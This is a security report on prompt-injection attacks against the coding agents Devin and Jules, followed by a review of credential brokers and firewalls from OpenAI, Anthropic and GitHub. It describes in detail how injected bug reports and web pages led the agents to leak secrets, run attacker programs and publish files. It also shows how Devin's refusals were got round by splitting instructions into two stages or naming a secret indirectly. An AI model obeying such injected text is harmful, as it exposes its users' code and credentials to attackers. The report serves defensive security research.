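Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* says that Rehberger paid $500 for 30 days of access to Devin, though Cognition later introduced a cheaper plan. He wrote the malicious bug reports and web pages himself and set up a server to receive any data Devin sent out. He also read Devin's system prompt, the instructions that list the agent's tools, to find features worth attacking. He did the tests in April 2025 and published them in three posts from 6 to 8 August. Three posts on Jules followed from 13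 to 15 August.

These tests show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed. Rehberger didn't count his attempts, and he could reword a prompt until it worked. His comments suggest that reliability varied a lot. Once Devin had followed a link to a page Rehberger controlled, attacks often worked the first time. Devin refused another attack until he split it into two stages, and Jules did not always follow his invisible instructions. A real attacker would also not know what a victim would ask the agent to do, or whether the agent would ever read the malicious text.

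### Three ways out of Jules

*The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises Rehberger's first post on Jules, about data theft, and his second, about remote control. Data could leave through images, a tool for reading web pages, and direct connections from the virtual machine.

The image route used the chat window where Jules reported its progress. Jules could include images from any web address in its replies. An attacker could use a prompt injection to tell Jules to show an image from the attacker's server, with private data added to the end of the image's address. When the user's browser requested the image to display the reply, it would send the data to the attacker.

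The user's browser makes this request, so a firewall around the virtual machine would not stop it. To block it, Google would have had to restrict which sites the chat window could load images from.

The tool Jules used to read web pages offered a similar route, because an attacker could have Jules fetch an address with private data added to it.

Direct connections could carry the most data. Programs in the virtual machine could contact any server, so an attacker who got Jules to run a command could have it upload an entire repository at once. This also made remote control possible, and Rehberger did not need to find an approved domain for his server, which he had needed to do with Codex.

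He calls this sequence the AI Kill Chain. A prompt injection reaches the agent, the agent uses its own permissions on the attacker's behalf, and its tools run without approval from a person, who could have stopped the attack.

### Invisible instructions in a bug report

Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* describes a GitHub issue that appeared to ask for one harmless code comment but also contained invisible text. That text used Unicode "tag" characters, which correspond to ordinary letters and punctuation. Most software doesn't display these characters, but a language model still receives them, and Google's Gemini models, which Jules used, often followed instructions written this way.

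The hidden text contained instructions for Jules to add a function, then compile and test the program. Jules wrote a plan, which the system approved automatically, then added the function and ran the code. Rehberger calls the function a backdoor, but it only printed a message saying he had been there. The test showed that a stranger could use invisible text to get Jules to add code to a project and run it. Jules might have been more likely to refuse a function that did real damage.

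Since June 2025, developers had been able to start a task by adding the label "jules" to an issue. Rehberger tried this on 15 August, the day he published the post. Jules copied the issue's full text, including the hidden characters, which its interface did not display either. The extra function appeared in the detailed steps of the plan, so a developer who opened and read them could have noticed it. But Jules was meant for people who wanted to do something else while it worked, many of whom would not have read the plan.

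A week earlier, Google had added a "critic", a second agent that checked each proposed change for bugs and security problems. Rehberger does not mention it. His test doesn't show whether the critic would have caught a real backdoor, because a function that printed one line would have given it little to flag.

The hidden characters have little legitimate use today beyond a few flag emoji, so Google could fairly easily have had Jules remove them from an issue before the model saw it, without waiting for a better model. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up*, the index to Rehberger's August series, lists the same weakness as fixed in Amp Code, a competing coding agent.

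### A "support tool" for Devin

Rehberger took control of Devin's machine through a GitHub issue that mentioned a support tool and linked to his website. When he asked Devin to look into the issue, it followed the link, downloaded the program and tried to run it. The first attempt failed because the file did not have execute permission. Devin added the permission and tried again, and the program connected to Rehberger's server.

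Rehberger could then type commands on the machine and look through its files. Devin tended to cancel the program soon afterwards, so he set up his server to send its first commands as soon as the machine connected. He said this could extract secrets within milliseconds.

Devin had treated the missing permission as an obstacle to finishing its task. This persistence is useful to developers, who don't want a coding agent to give up at the first error message. But it also means that an attacker's instructions don't have to be exactly right.

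### Secrets in Devin's environment

Devin had a built-in manager for passwords and keys. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* explains that Devin received these secrets as environment variables while it worked, so any program it ran could read them.

In the first demonstration, a GitHub issue about a runtime error contained instructions to send the environment variables to Rehberger's server. Devin's first attempts failed because it wrote the command incorrectly, but it corrected the mistakes without help and the server received the variables.

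In the second demonstration, Devin wrote a short program to encode the variables so they would fit in a web address, then opened the address in its browser. In a related test, it pasted access tokens for Slack and the work-tracking service Jira into an outside website. Rehberger had used the same trick earlier on Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, and OpenAI had taken measures against it.

Devin's chat window also loaded images from any site, which allowed the same kind of leak as in Jules. Devin sometimes refused when a prompt asked for a secret by its exact name, but describing the secret less directly avoided the refusal.

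One of Cognition's defences did work. Slack can automatically visit a link in a message to generate a preview, which would send any data in the link to the linked server. Rehberger had Devin post a link containing a secret in invisible characters, but no preview request arrived, so he concluded that Cognition had turned previews off for Devin's messages. The secret reached his server only when he clicked the link himself. A victim might well click it too, since it looked ordinary.

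### A public address for private files

Devin could also give a program on its machine a public web address. Cognition intended this to let developers try out a website while Devin was still building it. Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* describes how Rehberger used the feature to publish the machine's files.

Devin refused when Rehberger gave it all the instructions at once, so he split them across two web pages. The first page contained instructions to start a small web server that offered Devin's files, and then visit the second page. The second contained instructions to make the server public and reveal its new address through an image in the chat. Devin followed both sets of instructions without asking the user, and Rehberger opened the files from outside. He found no firewall limiting who could visit the address.

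Each stage looked fairly normal for a coding agent, which often starts web servers and shares previews. Rehberger (2025) writes in *Agentic ProbLLMs*, slides from a December 2025 talk, that Devin often refused the single-stage version but the two-stage version worked consistently. A model that judges each request separately can easily miss a harmful combination.

A list of approved outside sites might not have prevented this, because visitors reached the files through Cognition's own feature, at a public address on a domain that Cognition used for such previews. Rehberger recommended that the user approve each use of the feature outside the chat, where text from a web page could not influence the answer.

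### What outlasts a disposable machine

Suppose a company asks one of these agents to fix its online shop, and a malicious bug report gives an attacker control of the agent's machine, which holds the shop's source code and the password for a test database. The attacker loses access to the machine when the task ends, but much of what it contained is still useful to them.

| What the attacker can reach | During the task | After the machine is gone |
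|---|---|---|
| The repository | Read and copy it | The attacker keeps the copy |
| Secrets given to the task | Read and use them | They work until they expire or the owner cancels them |
| The agent's changes to the code | Add or alter code | The changes take effect if someone merges them |
| The company's private network | Only if the company connected the machine to it | This access ends, unless the attacker has broken into another system |

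The source code may be valuable in itself, and it can help the attacker find flaws in the shop's website. A secret can be worth more, depending on what it gives access to. The password for a test database of invented customers is worth little, unless the company used the same password for the real database.

Changes to the code could do the most lasting damage. The agent's machine may be deleted within an hour, but a merged backdoor will run on the company's servers until somebody removes it. The attacker has to get it past a reviewer, who can see the changed code even if the instructions behind it were invisible. But reviewers are busy. Google reported more than 140,000 public commits (saved code changes) from Jules by 6 August 2025, less than three months after launch. *Trust but Verify?*, by Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, examines 4,022 pull requests from coding agents and starts from the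 concern that people cannot review such changes as fast as agents produce them. Rehberger did not try to get his function merged, so his tests don't show how a reviewer would have reacted.

The last row of the table applied mainly to Devin. Rehberger advised Cognition to tell customers plainly not to connect Devin to a company network. He warned that an attacker could move from Devin's machine to other systems, but did not demonstrate this.

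An attacker who controls a disposable machine still cannot read files on the developer's own computer or secrets that the task never received, and can reach other repositories only with a stolen credential. Neither Rehberger's Devin posts nor Willison's summaries of the Jules research describe an escape to the host or access to another customer's machine. The tests could succeed without either, so they provide little evidence of how strong that boundary was.

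According to Google's *Environment setup*, however, Jules saved a snapshot of the machine after a setup script succeeded and reused it for later tasks on the same repository. As with Codex's saved containers, a malicious package installed during setup could affect those tasks. If Jules saved the snapshot only at the end of setup, as the documentation describes, an attack that began later through a bug report would not have entered it.

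### Google's and Cognition's responses

On 22 February 2024, Rehberger first told Google that its models followed invisible instructions. Google accepted the report as a valid bug and passed it to the product team. Google's models were less capable then, and he found that they followed the hidden text much more often after Google released Gemini 2.5 in 2025. On 26 May 2025, a week after the launch of Jules, he reported that Jules had inherited the problem.

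Google asked to see his posts before publication, and he sent them about a week ahead. By 15 August, nearly 18 months after the first report, he had heard nothing about a fix. In his December slides he wrote that Google had still not dealt with the problem in its models, including the new Gemini 3, or in their API. Google could have filtered the text in Jules alone, but there is no public confirmation that it did.

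Rehberger reported all the Devin findings to Cognition on 6 April 2025. The company acknowledged them a few days later but did not answer his questions about fixes or publication. He published the first post 122 days after his report. His advice to Cognition included blocking outgoing connections by default, warning customers that a prompt injection could expose any secret on the machine, and watching for downloads from untrusted sites.

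Willison noticed that many of the flaws in Rehberger's August series were still unfixed after 90 or 120 days. He thought most of them would be hard to fix without making the products much less useful, and that some of the products were "simply insecure as designed". This reasonably explains the open internet connection, because a coding agent needs packages and documentation. Even so, OpenAI kept Codex's agent offline by default, and GitHub limited its coding agent's access, as *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes. The explanation is weaker for the other flaws. Few developers need a chat window that loads images from any site, and asking them before making a machine's files public would take a few seconds.

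### Internet access and secrets since the tests

Google added a way to store environment variables for a repository in Jules seven weeks after Rehberger published his Jules research. According to Google's *Use Environment Variables In Jules* (2025), dated 1 October, developers had to turn the variables on for each task. Jules could then read them until the task ended, and developers could not change the setting after the task began.

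Deciding for each task whether to give the agent secrets was a useful protection, since a task that only corrected a help page did not need a database password. But when a task did need one, the agent had access to the password while it was online and reading outside text. OpenAI's Codex removes secrets before that stage. Google's announcement contains no warning about prompt injection.

In July 2026 Google's *FAQ* for Jules still described a virtual machine with internet access and mentioned no list of approved sites. It told users they were responsible for the code they ran and should not store secrets in their repositories. The page was partly out of date, because it still called Jules a public beta, a stage that had ended in August 2025. But it is good evidence that Google had not announced a more restricted network.

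According to Europa Press' *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules* (2026), Google announced on 29 October 2026 that it would gradually close Jules and bring its abilities into Antigravity, a development platform built around AI agents. 24 Канал's *Google закриває AI-агента Jules менш ніж за два роки після запуску* (2026) reports that users can continue existing sessions until 11 November 2027 and only view them after that. If that date is right, Jules will keep handling private code for another year.

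Users can also export their data, including environment variables and complete activity logs. An export may contain working passwords, so users should store it as carefully as the passwords themselves. Developers who stop using Jules are safer if they replace those passwords and remove its access to their repositories in GitHub's settings.

Moving to Antigravity won't necessarily end the problems Rehberger found, because two of the three routes by which data could leave Jules reappeared in its replacement. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports that data could leave through Antigravity's own page-reading tool. In June 2026, 0DIN's *Faking the pipeline* described a leak through images, in which a web page with instructions hidden in its title got the agent to read a planted API key from the environment variables and put it in an image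 address. The user had told the agent to do what the page said, which made the attack easier. Both reports concern an agent working on the developer's own computer, so they do not show how Google will protect the remote tasks it is moving from Jules.

Less is publicly known about Devin. *Devin Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security company Adversa AI that was online in August 2026, states that Devin's cloud sessions still ran tools without approval and that injected instructions could make Devin read secrets in environment variables. It adds that Devin's interface masked secrets on screen but not in data sent out through commands, the browser or images.

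This assessment seems to rely largely on Rehberger's 2025 demonstrations rather than new tests. It also lists Slack's link previews among the routes that leaked secrets, although Rehberger found that they did not. It is therefore weak evidence of how Devin behaved in 2026.

Neither Google nor Cognition has publicly confirmed a fix for any of the Jules or Devin attacks that Rehberger demonstrated, though either may have fixed some of them without announcing it. Google's documentation suggests that Jules kept at least its open internet connection. A Devin customer would have to ask Cognition or repeat the tests to find out whether the attacks still work.

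## Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Devin could use its secrets but could also leak them, whereas Codex deletes secrets before the model can do either. A credential broker lets the agent use a secret without having a copy. The broker is a service outside the sandbox that holds the secret and adds it to approved requests as they leave the sandbox.

Anthropic adopted this design after first keeping credentials inside the sandbox. The first version of Claude Managed Agents, its hosting service for agents that other companies build, ran everything for a session in one container. hi120ki's *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* explains that an attacker could have stolen a token just by getting Claude to read the environment variables.

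### How a broker handles a request

Suppose an agent has to read bug reports in a private GitHub repository.

1. The developer gives the GitHub token to the broker and lists the addresses that may receive it.
2. Code in the sandbox writes a request to GitHub, with a placeholder where the token would normally go.
3. The request leaves the sandbox and reaches the broker, which checks the destination against the developer's list.
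4. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
5. GitHub replies, and the broker passes the reply back to the sandbox.

If code in the sandbox prints the variable that should hold the token, it gets the placeholder, which GitHub would reject if a thief used it. The hosting company Vercel and the container company Docker also keep credentials outside their sandboxes this way.

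According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, model-written code can read a stored secret once a developer puts it in the sandbox's environment. Storing a secret in a password manager therefore doesn't give the same protection as keeping it outside the sandbox.

The broker has to decrypt a request to insert the token, so whoever runs the broker can read the request. Pluto Security points out that Anthropic can see the content of all traffic leaving Claude Managed Agents, which may rule out the service for companies with strict confidentiality requirements.

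### Vault credentials in OpenAI's hosted agents

OpenAI rents hosted sandboxes to developers who build their own agents. A developer can store a secret in a vault, OpenAI's credential store, and attach the vault to a session. As OpenAI described it in late 2026, the sandbox receives a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox supplies the real secret. Nobody can read the secret back from the vault, including the developer who stored it.

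The developer writes two lists, one of the sites the sandbox can contact and one of the sites that can receive the secret. If a sandbox needs both GitHub and a package site, the proxy adds the GitHub token only to requests for GitHub. Both lists take exact host names, which avoids the problem with the azure.com entry in Codex's preset, which also covered servers that strangers rent under that domain.

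The vault protects only the secrets stored in it. OpenAI leaves outbound access open by default, so if a developer stores a token in the vault but changes no other settings, source code can still be sent from the sandbox to any server.

The proxy supplies secrets only over encrypted web connections, and the code has to pass the placeholder unchanged in a request header. Because the code has only the placeholder, it also can't use the secret in calculations such as signing. The Go developer whose repositories accepted only signed changes would still have needed a signing key in the sandbox, and programs in Amazon's interpreter sign their requests with the role's credentials. For such cases, OpenAI recommends keeping the key in the developer's own application, which signs on the agent's behalf.

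For Managed Agents, Anthropic lets developers choose whether its proxy replaces placeholders with real secrets in a request's headers, its body, or both. If the body is included, injected code could post a public comment containing the placeholder on an approved site, and the proxy would put the real secret in the comment. This attack is an inference from the documentation. Developers can avoid the risk by allowing replacement only in headers.

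Code can still read every value a developer sets as an ordinary environment variable. Vault secrets for web requests also don't work in sandboxes that developers run on their own machines. Those sandboxes contain a readable key, though OpenAI says the key can only be used to connect environments to its service.

A developer who suspects an attack has to cancel the session and revoke the token at GitHub. If the developer only deletes the secret from the vault, the running session continues and the token still works at GitHub. Replacing the secret affects only new sessions.

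### Anthropic's Git proxy

OpenAI's proxy handles web requests in general, while Anthropic built one specifically for GitHub. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the original design, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Code on the web in October 2025. The virtual machine holds only a substitute for the real GitHub token. Before exchanging the substitute for the real token, the proxy checks the Git program's request, such as which branch it would push (upload changes) to.

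This lets the proxy refuse actions that the real token would allow. According to Anthropic, in November 2026 the proxy rejected attempts to delete branches and answered API requests only for repositories attached to the session. It also blocked GraphQL, GitHub's second type of API, even when a program supplied its own token. Anthropic gives no reason for blocking GraphQL, but a single query can cover many repositories, which makes it harder to check.

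By then Anthropic had dropped the branch check, which the proxy still made in July, and told users to set branch protection rules on GitHub instead. It also says a rule won't stop Claude if the connected GitHub access can bypass it, as an administrator's access often can.

This change weakened protection for projects without branch rules. If a prompt injection gets Claude to push a backdoor to an unprotected main branch, the code can enter the project without a pull request review.

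Anthropic improved its handling of other secrets over the same months. In July, developers could store an API key only in an environment variable. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* shows that by September customers on the Pro and Max plans could keep keys outside the sandbox, and by November Team and Enterprise customers could too. Anthropic calls these keys network secrets. Its proxy adds them to every request to a listed site, so the code doesn't need a placeholder.

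Adding a network secret also allows connections to its site, even if the environment's network settings would otherwise block them. OpenAI instead requires developers to approve the connection separately.

Setup scripts can't use network secrets, because a session connects to the proxy only after setup. Anthropic's proxy also never adds network secrets to requests for the main public package sites. A developer with private packages on npm's public site may therefore have to put the password in the setup script or an environment variable, where anyone who uses the environment can read it.

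Code in the virtual machine can also read any GitHub token that a developer adds by hand, and presumably the credential for the Git proxy, which is short-lived and works only for that session.

The source code has less protection than the token. Anthropic warns that data may leave through its API even when a session's network access is off. In November the default allowlist also included every address under amazonaws.com, where anyone can rent storage.

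### The firewall around GitHub's coding agent

GitHub's Copilot coding agent, now called Copilot cloud agent, has a firewall that restricts which addresses the agent can contact. This makes a stolen secret harder to send out, but it does not hide secrets from code as a broker would.

According to GitHub, the firewall always allows the GitHub hosts that Copilot needs. By default, it also allows a recommended list of sites for packages and containers. When it blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that made the request. An unfamiliar address could alert a developer to an attack.

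A rule can permit a single folder on a site, so a company could let the agent download one project's packages from a shared server without giving it access to the rest of the server. OpenAI's lists of host names can't limit access this way.

Developers have been able to turn the firewall off since July 2025 (GitHub, 2025). In April 2026, GitHub announced that an organisation could enforce the firewall across all its repositories and stop their administrators from adding addresses (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). Unless an organisation does so, each repository's administrators choose its settings.

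The firewall covers only programs that the agent starts with its command-line tool. It does not cover setup steps, so a malicious package could send data anywhere while it installs, as one could in Codex. It also does not cover servers that give the agent extra tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). GitHub warns that "sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall".

GitHub's firewall guide doesn't cover which credentials code can read. According to a training course from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, developers can add environment variables and secrets to the agent's environment, where programs the agent runs can presumably read them.

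GitHub also limits what the agent can do with its own access. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* explains that the agent's credentials allow only a simple form of push. GitHub's automated workflows do not run on the agent's changes until someone with write access approves them, and the person who requested the work can't approve the pull request. These checks would help even if an attacker fully controlled the agent.

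### An attempted token theft

Suppose an agent is fixing a company's billing software, and a bug report contains a hidden instruction to send the repository token to an attacker's server. The token gives write access to 12 repositories and expires in eight hours. The model follows the instruction, and the network lets the request through.

If the token is in the container, as it was when BeyondTrust stole one from Codex, the attacker can copy all 12 repositories from their own computer, even after the agent is stopped.

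With a broker, the attacker gets only a placeholder credential and has to act through the agent while the session lasts. What they can do depends on what the broker checks.

| What the attacker tries | Token in the container | Broker checks the address | Broker also checks the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the token from another computer | Works until it expires or the company revokes it | Fails | Fails |
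| Read the other 11 repositories | Works | Works during the session | Fails |
| Add a backdoor to the billing software | Works | Works during the session | Works during the session, if GitHub's rules allow the push |
| Copy the billing code to an outside server | Works if the network allows it | Works if the network allows it | Works if the network allows it |

OpenAI's vault checks only the address, so the proxy would also insert a token that opens other repositories. A developer who uses the vault should therefore store a token that can open only the billing repository. Anthropic's proxy also checks which repository an API request or source archive download is for, but Anthropic does not describe the same check for ordinary Git commands. In September, Anthropic warned that a session could access any repository the connected GitHub account could see, and advised companies to restrict access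 on GitHub itself.

### Misusing a credential in place

A broker prevents an attacker from stealing a credential, but the attacker can still use it through the agent for anything the broker allows. When the session ends, the attacker can't send new requests, but a backdoor they have already pushed remains in the repository. A token with administrator rights could give them lasting access, because GitHub's API lets such a token add a new access key to a repository, which the attacker could keep.

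Anthropic's auto-fix feature lets Claude watch a pull request and reply to reviewers from the user's GitHub account. Some projects automatically deploy software when a certain comment appears, and Anthropic warns that Claude's replies can trigger this. An attacker who could influence the wording of a reply might therefore start a deployment without seeing a password. Anthropic suggests leaving auto-fix off in repositories where a comment can trigger a deployment.

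hi120ki found that in Claude Managed Agents, anyone with API access to a company's workspace could attach any credential vault in it to a session. One employee could therefore have an agent read a colleague's private notes with that colleague's permissions. This is a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority for someone who should not have it. The vault also could not narrow a token's permissions, so a Slack token that could read and post messages could do both in every session that used it.

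hi120ki published a separate interface through which employees can register only their own credentials. The company also has to keep them out of Anthropic's console and choose the right vault for each person's session.

### Outside tests

These accounts of OpenAI's vault, Anthropic's Git proxy and GitHub's firewall rely on the companies' own documents, which are good evidence of the limits the companies admit but weaker evidence that the protections work. Amazon, for example, promised "complete isolation" in its sandbox mode while DNS lookups could still leave the sandbox.

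Pluto Security tested some of the same ideas in Claude Managed Agents around April 2026. Its researchers created agents and, from inside the sandbox, removed the proxy settings, tried direct connections to the internet and requested the metadata endpoint. Every attempt to bypass the proxy failed. The sandbox had no direct DNS, so the kind of DNS tunnelling that worked at OpenAI and Amazon would have had no obvious route.

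Pluto Security also confirmed that the agent could read environment variables, attached files and its own system prompt, so any token in them was exposed. By default, the sandbox could contact the whole internet and all built-in tools ran without approval. The network controls that had withstood testing therefore protected only customers who had turned them on.

The company concludes that the vault prevents credential theft no matter how sophisticated the prompt injection is. This claim fairly describes the design, but it holds only if the proxy has no flaws and no approved site returns the secret in a reply.

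hi120ki similarly writes that code in the sandbox "simply has no way to access credentials". But the same review says that the service embeds a repository token in the local Git settings when it clones a project. Git normally keeps such a token in plain text. hi120ki reviewed the design and did not attack it, so it remains unclear whether code could have read that token.
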